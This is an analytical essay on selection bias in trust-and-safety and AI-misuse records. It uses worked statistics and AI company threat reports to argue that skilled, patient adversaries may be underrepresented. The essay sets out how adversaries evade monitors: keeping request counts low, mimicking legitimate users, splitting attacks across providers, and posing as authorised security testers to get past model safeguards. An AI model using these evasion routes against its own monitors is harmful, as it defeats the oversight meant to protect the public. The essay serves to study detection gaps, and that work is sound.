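# Selection effects in abuse data: what caught adversaries reveal about uncaught ones

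## What is abuse data, and how does a case get into it?

Abuse data are the records that online services keep of accounts, content and operations they have identified as breaking their rules. Examples include a social network's files on fake accounts and an AI company's logs of people who tried to write malware with its model. Trust and safety teams detect this misuse and act against it. Adversaries are people, or possibly AI systems, that break the rules and try to avoid detection. A selection effect occurs when the way cases enter the record makes the recorded cases differ from all cases. With abuse data, the worry is that services catch mostly careless and unskilled adversaries, so anyone who learned about adversaries from the record would think them clumsier than they are.

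*Fighting the Forever War*, a draft textbook by Stamos, Grossman and Pfefferkorn for a Stanford course, defines abuse as the technically correct use of a product to cause harm. For example, a user might send a threat, which the network delivers exactly as its engineers intended. Such abuse is a problem for trust and safety, whereas hacking a database to extract its contents is a problem for information security. Trust and safety work requires policy writers, moderators, investigators who trace networks of accounts, and engineers who build classifiers, which are programs that score content for likely violations.

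Adversaries learn from enforcement. *Organizing for Innovation*, an essay by the person who led Facebook's campaign against the Islamic State from 2016, calls trust and safety a practice of "adversarial adaptation". Facebook's contractors collected the group's new propaganda from the messaging app Telegram and fingerprinted it, often before supporters had posted it on Facebook, so that Facebook could recognise each piece on upload. Supporters responded by working faster, editing the material to confuse the matching, and organising less formally on Facebook. They also plotted on Telegram, out of Facebook's reach.

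Abuse data interests researchers who study deceptive AI, meaning AI systems that mislead their developers or overseers about their actions or aims, because it is a long record of real adversaries who know that someone is watching. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) lists deceptive behaviour among the open problems of making AI systems do what people intend, and takes design lessons from cybersecurity and immunology, which also deal with opponents that adapt. In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025) argued that AI safety should build on two decades of trust and safety experience, and complained that the two communities mostly hold separate discussions. Borrowing methods is fairly easy, but using caught adversaries as evidence about uncaught ones is harder, because the conclusions depend on who is in the record.

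Alex Stamos faced this problem in September 2017, when he was Facebook's chief security officer. The company had found hundreds of fake accounts and about $100,000 of advertising by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda organisation, and a director on the board's audit committee asked whether that was all of it. Stamos said no, there was quite possibly a great deal more. No other company had disclosed similar findings, so Facebook had nothing to compare its own with.

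### From an act to a published case

Stamos and colleagues follow a hypothetical case through SnickSnack, an invented social network where a ring that sells access to exploited children advertises with videos of them dancing. The case passes through a series of filters, each of which would have removed some other cases.

The ring enters the log only if it uses the service. Some people work elsewhere from the start, and others leave after a refusal. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, who asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused, and the campaign apparently went ahead without it. The user also described colleagues running downloadable AI models on their own machines, where OpenAI cannot see what they do. Even an operation that uses the service may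 do only part of its work there. Much of what one Russian front organisation published was original research by local employees who seemingly had no idea whom they were working for, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

The service must also be able to see the act and must still hold the data when someone looks. SnickSnack's investigator needs a manager's permission to open the ring's private messages. The ring discusses a price with a buyer in those messages, then moves the conversation to a rival app known for privacy. If the ring and the buyer had started there, SnickSnack would have had no messages to read.

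Next, a monitor, which can be a person, a classifier or an AI model, has to flag the activity. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company's leads on misuse of its Claude models come from detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and openly available information. Social networks also rely on user reports, which are noisy. Early in Facebook's campaign, more than 90 percent of the reports of terrorist material were wrong. On SnickSnack, a manager doing routine quality checks notices a dozen seemingly unrelated accounts that post similar videos with identical phrases, and might well have missed them if they had varied their wording.

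A flagged case still needs someone to review it. *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), explains that services raise or lower the threshold for review, and that the volume of incoming cases should match the number of reviewers available. Cases that score just below the threshold go unreviewed, and when there are more cases than reviewers can handle, serious ones can wait or go unreviewed too.

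Reviewers then have to confirm a violation, and ambiguous cases are left out of the data. None of the dancing videos breaks SnickSnack's rules, so the investigator makes progress only after finding that accounts with different phone numbers all came from one handset. Using a dozen handsets would have hidden that link. At an AI company, the ambiguity is often about the user's purpose, because people who defend networks ask for some of the same code as people who attack them.

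Companies ban the accounts of confirmed violators and often publish the number of bans, but that number is hard to interpret. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million for January to June 2026, up from the 1.45 million its January edition gave for the previous half-year. More abuse could explain this nearly eightfold rise, but so could better detection or stricter enforcement of rules that have little to do with malice. For example, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, the company also bans accounts opened from unsupported countries. One person can also hold many accounts, and some people whose accounts were banned did nothing wrong.

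Investigators name the actor only "where the evidence allows", in Anthropic's words. Security firms have done this work for longer. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) examines 629 public reports that such firms published from 2009 to 2018. In about half of them, the firms tied the activity to a particular state with reasonable confidence. Actors who hide their identity well remain in the log as anonymous accounts or under a code name.

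Most cases are never published. The SnickSnack case ends in an internal slide deck, and Anthropic shares its findings with governments, partners and the public "when relevant". The cases that do become threat reports have usually expanded, because investigators start from one lead and work outward. The investigation behind OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) began with some AI-generated social media posts and led to a fake think tank with copied academic papers and an index favorable to Russia. Much of the evidence in such reports is text the actors typed. OpenAI warned that it could not verify what scammers had written about their victims and earnings. In the Takaichi case, its investigators searched the public internet for a hashtag the user had mentioned and found a small number of uses.

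### Caught for carelessness, published for novelty

These filters do not all favour the same people. Detection probably favours the careless. In an extreme example, a worker in a scam network that OpenAI banned asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave "scammer" as an occupation. Publication favours striking cases. *A tale of two cybers* describes security firms' public reports as "a subset of the subset" of threats, chosen for an unusual method, a prominent victim or a prominent attacker. Only 82 of the 629 reports discussed a threat to civil society groups such as activists and journalists, and only 22 made it their main subject. Attackers can often use cheap, generic methods against these groups, and the firms publish partly to advertise their skill to customers who can pay.

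AI companies sell something else, so that motive may apply to them only in part, but they share the preference for unusual cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) opens by warning that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel the company had identified.

A less visible kind of selection depends on how much detail a case contains. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which Anthropic published in June 2026, analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic summarised what each user had done, extracted the techniques and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The 832 were a subset of the accounts banned for such activity, chosen because they had enough detail to map. For scale, Anthropic banned 1.45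 million accounts for all reasons in six of those months. Someone who ran a whole intrusion through Claude would have left far more to map than someone who asked three innocent-looking questions, so the sample probably leans towards heavy and explicit users, whatever their skill.

So the full log may make adversaries look clumsier than they are, while the published cases may make the typical offender look more impressive. We can't assume these errors cancel, because the published cases are the most interesting ones from the log, and they also leave out everyone the monitors missed.

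### Skill, concealment and patience

"Sophistication" can refer to an actor's technical skill, concealment or patience. Technical skill is what the actor can build or break, concealment is how well they hide from the monitor in question, and patience is their willingness to go slowly, spread the work out and wait. An actor can be strong in one and weak in another. Anthropic describes an extortionist who did considerable engineering to search 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code, but who also exposed the address of a server used in the scheme. The Chinese effort that OpenAI described was sustained and apparently employed hundreds of people, but OpenAI learned its extent from one user who asked ChatGPT to polish the status reports.

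When Guru and colleagues score an account's risk, they rate its technical sophistication separately from the tactics it used to evade detection. Claude grades sophistication from the user's prompts and tool use, so the grade covers only the skill that shows in the log. Anthropic's investigators no longer regard sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, because AI now supplies so much of it.

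More than four in five of the 832 accounts used Claude for what the ATT&CK catalogue calls defence evasion, such as disguising malicious code from a victim's security software, but they did so in prompts that Anthropic could read. An actor can be very good at hiding from victims and very bad at hiding from the AI company, and only hiding from the company affects who is missing from its log. Technical skill helps a case get published, but patience and concealment from the company should keep it from being found at all.

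### What a log can measure

Three measures describe how well a monitor works and how much there is to find. Precision is the share of its flags that are real violations. The detection rate, which statisticians call recall, is the share of all real violations that it catches. Prevalence is the share of all activity that is violating, caught or not. Suppose a service has 10,000 accounts and its monitor flags 100 of them:

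| | Violating | Not violating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 9,780 | 9,900 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is 80 out of 100, or 80 percent. The detection rate is 80 out of 200, or 40 percent, and prevalence is 200 out of 10,000, or 2 percent.

The log holds only the row of flagged accounts. If reviewers check those 100 carefully, they learn the precision. They can't learn the detection rate or the prevalence from the log, because both depend on how many violators the monitor missed. If it had missed 720 instead of 120, the detection rate would be 10 percent and the prevalence 8 percent, but the log would still contain 80 real violations and 20 false alarms.

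Published counts often don't give even the precision. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, a critique of the reporting rules in the European Union's Digital Services Act, gives an example from Meta, Facebook's parent company. Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that wrongful removals increased, but it doesn't show how many there were, because many people never appeal. TSPA's *Foundational Statistics for T&S Data* likewise describes appeals in general as a convenience sample, skewed towards borderline decisions and mistakes. Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 have the same limit. Users filed 398,000 appeals and won 42,000, about one in nine, but the appeals amounted to only 3.5 percent of the bans.

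Davy compares the unseen remainder to the "dark figure" of crime, the offences that nobody reports to the police. Criminologists have to estimate it from surveys of victims. Davy argues that a platform is better placed because it can observe all the activity on its own service and have people judge a sample of it. TSPA calls prevalence a "premium metric" because measuring it normally takes careful review of a random sample of everything on the platform, and the rarer the violation, the larger the sample has to be. The method also assumes that reviewers recognise a violation when they see one. They usually recognise spam, but an account whose owner has taken care to look ordinary may get past the reviewer as easily as it got past the monitor, and the estimate will then count it as clean.

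## Why would skilled and patient adversaries be missing from the records?

Some adversaries take more care than others to look ordinary. The argument that abuse data make adversaries look clumsier than they are needs three premises:

1. Adversaries differ in sophistication.
2. Services catch a smaller share of the sophisticated adversaries than of the rest.
3. The record contains only the adversaries whom the service caught.

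Therefore sophisticated adversaries make up a smaller share of the record than of all adversaries.

Few people would deny that adversaries differ, and the third premise follows from the definition of abuse data. Researchers who work from published threat reports also accept that premise. *Attackers reveal their arsenal* (2024), an analysis of techniques in the ATT&CK catalogue, warns that its data contain only what security experts identified and reported, so attackers may have used other techniques that nobody detected. Whether services catch a smaller share of sophisticated adversaries is still an open question, and the answer depends on how one defines sophistication and how long one is prepared to wait for detection.

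### How large is the distortion?

Let s be the share of adversaries who are sophisticated, d1 the detection rate for them, and d2 the detection rate for everyone else. The sophisticated share of the caught is then

s·d1 / (s·d1 + (1−s)·d2)

Suppose 1,000 adversaries use a service and 100 of them are sophisticated. The service catches 5 of the sophisticated ones (5 percent) and 540 of the other 900 (60 percent). Sophisticated adversaries are 10 percent of the population but only 0.9 percent of those in the log (5 out of 545). Of the 455 adversaries the service missed, 95 are sophisticated, or more than one in five.

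In terms of odds, the formula says that the odds that an adversary in the log is sophisticated equal the odds in the population multiplied by d1/d2. In the example, odds of 1 to 9 multiplied by 1/12 give 1 to 108. The mix in the log therefore depends on the ratio of the two detection rates, not on how high they are. A monitor that caught 0.5 percent of the sophisticated adversaries and 6 percent of the rest would, on average, produce a smaller log with the same mix. Likewise, a service that doubles its detection rate for everyone will catch more people, but its log will underrepresent sophisticated adversaries as much as before.

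### Two worlds with the same log

In practice nobody hands the service the values of s, d1 and d2. It has the 5 and the 540, and quite different populations could have produced them:

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 100 | 10 |
| Detection rate for them | 5% | 50% |
| Sophisticated adversaries caught | 5 | 5 |
| Other adversaries | 900 | 990 |
| Detection rate for them | 60% | 54.5% |
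| Other adversaries caught | 540 | 540 |
| Sophisticated adversaries missed | 95 | 5 |

Nobody can tell World A from World B using the log alone. The difference matters because 95 sophisticated adversaries are still active in World A, compared with five in World B. Both worlds contain 1,000 adversaries, and the service catches 545 of them in each, so even a perfect estimate of the overall detection rate would not distinguish the two worlds. The service would need a separate estimate of the detection rate for sophisticated adversaries.

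If reviewers have graded the cases correctly, the log shows that at least five sophisticated adversaries exist. A log with no such cases wouldn't show whether there are any. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and mentioned the safeguards that limit what those models will do for an attacker. The safeguards may have kept attackers away, but an attacker who got past both the safeguards and the monitors would have left the same empty record.

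Collecting more cases doesn't help. *Categorizing Selection Effects*, an essay that sorts these errors by their cause, notes that random measurement errors tend to average out in a larger sample, whereas more data from a biased process only makes people more confident in the wrong answer. With ten times as many adversaries, the log in World A would hold 50 sophisticated cases and 5,400 others, so the sophisticated share would still be 0.9 percent. The essay retells an ancient story in which Diagoras was shown paintings of sailors who had prayed to Poseidon and survived shipwrecks. He asked where the paintings were of those who had prayed and then drowned, and more paintings of survivors would not have answered his question.

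Trends have the same weakness. If the service in World A improves its detection of sophisticated adversaries from 5 to 10 percent, the log will contain ten of them instead of five. A reader could easily conclude that the threat had doubled, although the number of these adversaries had not changed.

### How adversaries stay out of the log

*Categorizing Selection Effects* distinguishes selection caused by an instrument's limits from selection caused by the subjects' choices. For example, a telescope that detects only objects above a certain brightness yields a sample of distant stars that are unusually bright. By contrast, when health insurance is sold at a flat rate, people who know they are ill are more eager to buy it, so the insured are sicker than the public. Both kinds of selection affect abuse data, because some adversaries happen to fall below a monitor's threshold, while others work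 out roughly where it is and stay under it.

The simplest way to avoid detection is to make fewer requests. If a monitor has a 2 percent chance of flagging each suspicious request, someone who makes 100 of them has an 87 percent chance of being flagged at least once, compared with about 10 percent for someone who makes five. Skilled adversaries need fewer requests because they can write most of the code themselves and ask a model only about the part that won't work.

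Early preparation also leaves fewer traces than the later stages of an attack. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) counted the types of data in which defenders might spot each attack technique relevant to healthcare. Techniques for getting stolen data out of a network averaged 5.0 types, while techniques for studying a target beforehand averaged 0.67. The earliest moves therefore lead to the fewest published reports, and the paper advises defenders to keep watching for them despite that gap.

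Intruders can also work where nobody is recording. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on the Google-owned firm's investigations of break-ins during 2025, describes groups that settle in devices at the edge of an organisation's network and in the software that runs its virtual machines. The usual security tools often can't run there. Some groups also clear the system logs, so investigators who later find the break-in cannot reconstruct it.

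Adversaries who have to act in view can avoid notice by behaving like ordinary users. According to Mandiant, intruders who stay for more than a year often prefer legitimate login details to custom malware, and they use the system's built-in tools so that their work looks like an administrator's. On AI services, adversaries commonly pose as professionals. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) relays a WIRED story about research by the security firm CrowdStrike into four groups that got around the models' safeguards, often by presenting their attacks as authorised security testing.

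Adversaries who behave like legitimate users are hard for a service to detect. If ten adversaries among ten million users behave in a way that one in a thousand legitimate users also does, a monitor that flags this behaviour will flag the ten adversaries and about 10,000 innocent people. A review team that has to clear a thousand innocent users for every adversary it finds will probably raise the threshold for flagging and miss the ten adversaries.

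Anthropic's own data provides some evidence of resemblance. Guru and colleagues observe that the highest-risk actors "often appear ordinary" in the type and number of techniques they use. An actor with the maximum risk score used 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. But Anthropic had caught and banned every account in the comparison, so the finding suggests that the most dangerous adversaries are hard to distinguish from other adversaries, not that they are hard to distinguish from legitimate users.

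Attackers can also split an attack across models from several providers, so each provider sees only part of it (Wehner, *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks*, 2026). Security firms have found campaigns that used more than one model. Deepwatch describes one that used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek for reasoning and Anthropic's Claude Code for running commands. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes another that used DeepSeek and a second commercial model.

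Splitting an attack across providers doesn't always lower the chance of being caught, because each provider has its own chance to notice. Suppose a single provider would catch the whole attack half the time. If two providers each have an independent 30 percent chance of catching their half, the chance that at least one notices is 51 percent, so splitting hasn't helped the attacker. If each half looks harmless enough to reduce each provider's chance to 10 percent, the combined chance is 19 percent. The attacker therefore has to divide the job so that the parts look much more harmless than the whole, which takes some understanding of what the monitors look for.

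### Leaving the service

Adversaries can also run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own machines. A provider then detects none of this use, however good its monitor is.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) expected attackers to move out of AI companies' sight soon. In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, a June 2025 comment on a new batch of cases from OpenAI, he wrote that such reports give a "brief" window into malicious use, because the models had not been good enough for this work a year earlier and attackers would be running their models locally a year later.

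Wehner took up the same question a year later, in June 2026, in IAPS's *The Attack Surface* (2026), a newsletter from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The essay replaces the date with conditions. Attackers may stay with hosted models for as long as those are clearly more capable, at least for some tasks. They will probably leave if any one of three things happens:

- open-weight models become roughly as cost-effective as hosted ones;
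- the safeguards on hosted models become too restrictive for running attacks;
- most attacks no longer need the most capable models.

A less capable open-weight model can be as cost-effective for an attacker as the best hosted models, since the attacker can run it for longer or build better software around it. Stricter safeguards on hosted models stop some attackers but give others a reason to switch to open-weight models, which is easiest for those with the skill and equipment to run their own. A company that tightened its safeguards might then see fewer and clumsier adversaries in its log, but it couldn't tell from the log how many of the missing attackers had given up.

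Schneier's forecast was too quick, at least for some attackers. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted up to August, and suspected state-sponsored groups were still among the users. The four groups CrowdStrike studied were active between May and August 2026 and mostly used versions of Claude, according to Bot Mutiny. But Anthropic's records can't show how many others had left, because people who leave stop generating records.

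Evidence about these adversaries has to come from the victims' side, and it is patchy. Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, cites research by the Taiwanese firm TeamT5 which found that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after handing routine work to DeepSeek and other open models. Lee's article adds that the companies behind the Chinese models do not report criminal use of their products. Moving to a provider that doesn't report misuse therefore keeps an attacker out of the public record about as well as running a model at home. Investigators often can't tell afterwards which model an attacker used. The Israeli firm Dream could not identify the model used in a nearly autonomous attack on Taiwanese government systems in July 2026, and OODA Loop's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* reports that TeamT5 could not always identify the model either.

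The law firm Mishcon de Reya suggests in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that more sophisticated actors may deliberately choose open-source models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. That is plausible, but attackers have other reasons to switch. TeamT5's chief analyst called DeepSeek fairly powerful with very weak safeguards against cyberattacks, which would also appeal to unskilled attackers, perhaps even more. If people leave mainly to save money or escape refusals, the records lose all kinds of adversaries, and the mix that remains may change little.

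Other sources don't fully fill the gap. Wehner calls providers' logs the clearest and most detailed information about how attackers use AI, and describes the limits of the alternatives. Researchers can read underground forums, but sophisticated attackers rarely share tools or information there. Researchers can also study published attack tools, but sophisticated attackers probably have better ones of their own. Finally, researchers can examine a break-in afterward, but victims don't disclose most attacks, and many investigations aren't thorough enough to establish whether AI was involved. Several of these sources miss the same attackers as the logs do, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they cover all attackers.

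### Skill at attacking and skill at hiding

If sophistication means skill at hiding from a particular monitor, the second premise is true almost by definition. Whether technically skilled adversaries are also missing from the records is an empirical question, and some evidence suggests they are not.

The four groups CrowdStrike studied differed considerably in skill. Geller (2026) reports in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* that two had sophisticated harnesses, the software that connects a model to outside tools and lets it act, and two had simple ones. All four, including the two with sophisticated harnesses, had made the basic mistake of leaving their infrastructure openly accessible on web servers, which is how the researchers could watch them work. Because this method could only find groups that had made that mistake, it cannot show how common such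 carelessness is among skilled attackers.

Criminologists have tested a similar idea about juvenile delinquents. Studies had repeatedly found lower IQ scores in this group, and sceptics suggested that less intelligent delinquents were more likely to get caught and so to end up in the studies. Moffitt and Silva (1988), in *IQ and delinquency*, compared 13-year-old delinquents with and without police records. The two groups did not differ significantly in IQ, and both scored lower than children with no history of delinquency. The result doesn't transfer neatly to state hackers, because offences at that age probably involve little planning and IQ is a poor measure of skill at hiding, but it shows that a plausible explanation based on who gets caught can fail when tested.

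Skilled adversaries may also choose not to hide. Concealment takes time and money, and economists have modelled offenders as concealing their activity only when the benefit outweighs that expense. An attacker who can replace a banned account in minutes has little reason to protect it. AI may also reduce the time and money that concealment takes for everyone. Wehner expects models to get better at minimizing the traces an operation leaves. If they do, the adversaries missing from the records would increasingly include unskilled people.

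### Skilled actors are hunted harder

Investigators put more effort into some adversaries than others. Of the commercial threat reports collected for *A tale of two cybers*, 57 (9 percent) discuss APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence and one of more than forty known groups. Anthropic likewise used the analysis by Guru and colleagues to expand its classifiers to detect techniques typical of its highest-risk accounts. This extra effort raises d1. If it raised d1 above d2, sophisticated adversaries would be over-represented in the log, the opposite of what the argument concludes.

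The number of reports shows where firms direct their attention and publicity, which is not quite the same as how many skilled adversaries they catch. More basically, investigators can hunt harder only for adversaries they already know something about. Suppose they know the habits of 20 of the 100 sophisticated adversaries in World A. The service catches 80 percent of those 20, which is 16, and 5 percent of the 80 whom nobody has studied, which is 4. The detection rate for sophisticated adversaries has risen from 5 to 20 percent, a real improvement. But four in five of the sophisticated adversaries in the log are now familiar ones, compared with one in five in the population. Detectors that learn from past catches would also skew the log toward familiar adversaries.

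### Long operations accumulate risk

The best objection to the argument is that someone who works slowly may be hard to spot in any given week, but monitors get many more weeks to spot them. If the chance of detection is p each week and the weeks are independent, the chance of getting caught within n weeks is 1 − (1−p)^n.

A patient adversary who runs a 2 percent risk of being caught each week for two years, or 104 weeks, has an 88 percent chance of being caught overall. A hasty adversary who runs a 30 percent risk each week and finishes in four weeks has a 76 percent chance. The patient adversary is one-fifteenth as likely to be caught in any given week, but more likely to be caught eventually. If there were 100 patient adversaries and 900 hasty ones, the service would eventually catch 88 and 684 of them, so the patient would make up 11.4 percent of the log, slightly more than their 10 percent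 share of the population. Over two years, a patient adversary would have to keep the weekly risk below about 1.4 percent to have a lower overall chance of being caught than the hasty one.

The result depends on the assumption that the weeks are independent. An adversary who has gone unnoticed for a year may have been lucky, or may be using a method that the monitor can't see, in which case another year adds no risk. Suppose half of the patient adversaries have a 4 percent chance of being caught each week and the other half have none. The average risk in the first week is still 2 percent, but over two years the service catches only 49 percent of the adversaries instead of 88, which is nearly all of the first half and none of the second.

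A long operation can also give the service time to improve its monitoring. When investigators learn a new warning sign, they can search old activity for it and may find operations that began long before, if someone kept the data. Mandiant found that intruders using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM had been inside networks for 393 days on average before anyone noticed them. Organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days, so the record of how the intruders got in had usually been deleted by then.

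### Caught eventually, or caught before the harm

The 88 percent is the patient adversary's chance of ever getting caught. A service usually cares more about catching people before they do harm, and the patient adversary is much harder to catch in time. If the patient adversary needs ten weeks to steal the files and then stays on to collect new ones, the chance of getting caught within those ten weeks is 18 percent. If the hasty adversary does the damage at the end of week four, the service has a 76 percent chance of preventing it. Only 2.6 percent of the adversaries the service stops in time would be patient ones, compared with 11.4 percent of those it eventually catches. Timing also affects published records, since a report that came out 26 weeks after the patient operation began would have had only a 41 percent chance of including it.

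Security firms measure dwell time, the number of days an intruder is present before being discovered. In Mandiant's investigations for 2025, the median was 14 days overall but 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had got themselves hired as remote IT workers. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, attributes the difference to criminal groups seeking immediate impact while spies and insiders try to stay as long as they can. All of these intruders count as caught, but a spy who has had four months to read an organisation's mail may already have everything worth taking.

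Some dwell times are short because the attackers revealed the break-in, rather than because defenders detected it. In 44 percent of ransomware cases, the victim learned of the break-in from the attackers, who wanted a ransom. Mandiant can measure dwell time only for break-ins that became known, so the median leaves out intruders who went unnoticed, whether they are still inside or took what they wanted and left.

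## What kinds of adversary appear in AI companies' enforcement records?

AI companies' enforcement records include skilled adversaries. Anthropic has caught an apparently Russian espionage group using Claude, and it has attributed thousands of fraudulent accounts to some of China's best-known AI developers. The claim that services catch only careless and unskilled adversaries is therefore false. A few such cases don't refute the weaker claim that services catch a smaller share of skilled adversaries than of others, because very different populations of adversaries can produce the same log. But the cases can still show which skilled adversaries get caught and, where the company explains it, how.

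### A year of banned accounts

The most systematic public evidence is the June 2026 study of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had found the accounts, and Guru and colleagues recorded 13,873 actions in them. In 69 percent of the accounts, users had asked Claude for help building tools, mostly malware. Users of only 54 accounts (6.5 percent) had used it for lateral movement, which means going from one machine to others inside a victim's network.

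The researchers infer that attackers use AI more to prepare attacks than to carry them out, but selection could produce the same pattern. A request for malware often reveals its purpose, while much of what attackers do inside a network resembles ordinary system administration, so Anthropic may recognise less of it. The study also found surprisingly little activity against cloud systems, which real attacks often target, and selection could explain that too.

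Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts:

- threat (up to 35 points): how clear the user's bad intent was, the user's technical sophistication, any matches with threat intelligence, and attempts to evade detection;
- vulnerability (up to 35 points): how much the model could help with the requested harm, and how far the interface let the user automate it;
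- impact (up to 30 points): scores from safety classifiers, and investigators' judgement of the actual or possible consequences.

The mean score was 46.8. Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, and no other technique predicted risk nearly as well.

Technical sophistication was a poor predictor of the rest of an account's score. The correlation was 0.28, which means sophistication accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation. The number of techniques an account used had a similar correlation, 0.27. When the researchers dropped sophistication from the score, the six riskiest accounts stayed in the same order and the ranking of all 832 barely changed. That result is not very surprising, because sophistication is only one of four components in a part of the score worth 35 points.

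The correlation of 0.28 covers only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail. It could well be higher among all attackers. If the most skilled attackers are also the most dangerous, and most of them escape, the data lack many of the cases that combine high skill with high risk, which lowers the correlation. Inaccurate grades would also lower it, and Claude could grade only the skill visible in the log.

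The account with the maximum score and an unremarkable 30 techniques belonged to GTG-1002, Anthropic's label for a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign that it reported in November 2025. The campaign broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries. It stood out because its operators built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that let it carry out long stretches of an intrusion and decide what to try next. People set the direction and controlled the final removal of data. The ATT&CK catalogue has no entry for this kind of coordination, so counting techniques misses it.

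### More dangerous attackers, or better detection?

The share of the accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the study year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues see this mainly as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more dangerous things, but they concede that improved detection may have contributed.

In principle, better detection could explain the whole rise. Suppose that half of all attackers were medium risk or higher throughout the year, and that Anthropic always caught 20 percent of the low-risk ones. If it caught 10 percent of the riskier ones in the first half of the year and 25 percent in the second, the riskier group's share of caught attackers would have risen from 33 to 56 percent even though the attackers had not changed.

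The researchers cite a shift in what users asked for as evidence of a real change. In the second half, they recorded 8.9 percent more searching for user accounts inside networks and 6.2 percent more automated data theft, but 12 percent less tool-building and 8.6 percent less phishing. These figures would appear if attackers were moving from preparation to live operations, but also if the monitor was getting better at recognising live operations.

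More detailed data collection by Anthropic looks like a weaker explanation. It should have raised the number of techniques recorded per account, but the median was 16 in both halves.

The scores could also have risen because Claude improved. They include how much the model could help with the requested harm, so the same request might have scored higher in early 2026 than in spring 2025. To separate these causes, Anthropic could run its later detectors over the earlier activity, if it still has the data, and score both halves as if the users had worked with the same model.

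### Impressive attacks by ordinary attackers

We would expect a low correlation between skill and risk if AI now supplies much of the skill. Anthropic argues in its September 2026 report that it does, and that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers. One of its examples is a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) who worked alone and targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics. The hacktivist got into at least 14 of them and built a search engine over tens of millions of stolen records so that people could look up members of a political movement by name. Another is a Chinese-speaking group that targeted roughly fifty organisations and had two undergraduates among its operators. One of the group's automated workflows found more than a dozen possible unknown software flaws in one month.

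Anthropic concludes that intent now distinguishes criminal groups from state services better than sophistication does. Its cases show that sophisticated attackers exist outside state services, but not how common they are, because the company chose the cases for being notable. The cases also don't show how capable the attackers were without AI. The hacktivist among them, for example, may already have been an excellent programmer who lacked time.

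Still, if Anthropic is even partly right, the records are harder to interpret. Investigators usually judge an adversary's technical skill from what the adversary built, and AI inflates that estimate. A service that records many impressive operations might be catching mostly people of ordinary skill with very good tools.

Attackers can also pass as legitimate customers of an AI service. The hacktivist worked for a month using only stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software access a model. The hacktivist's requests were mixed with those of the keys' owners, so the monitor had to find an intruder inside a legitimate customer's account.

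### Skilled organisations that Anthropic did catch

GTG-20006 is the hardest case for the argument, because Anthropic caught it even though few adversaries have more skill, patience or practice at hiding. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted Ukrainian and European governments, diplomats and makers of military drones. It automated most of its work with Claude. For example, when a security product detected one of its malware tools, AI agents changed the tool until the product no longer detected it.

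Anthropic doesn't say what first drew its attention to the group or how long the group had been using Claude. Anthropic may have had outside help, since Microsoft published a report on one of the group's methods in July 2026. The ban came late for many of the victims, because the group had already stolen hundreds of gigabytes of data, including mail from at least eight organisations. The group took elaborate steps to hide from its victims' security software, but it ran so much of the operation through Claude that Anthropic could reconstruct the work in great detail.

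Distillation campaigns are another strong counterexample. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and Anthropic treats it as illicit when a company does it covertly and on an industrial scale. It attributes such campaigns against Claude to seven AI developers based in China, and gives measurements for five of them:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period measured |
|---|---|---|
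| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |

These organisations have plenty of money and expertise. They hid by reaching Claude through proxy services that open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Anthropic says it finds such campaigns by looking for irregular patterns in account metadata and running classifiers trained to recognise extraction attempts.

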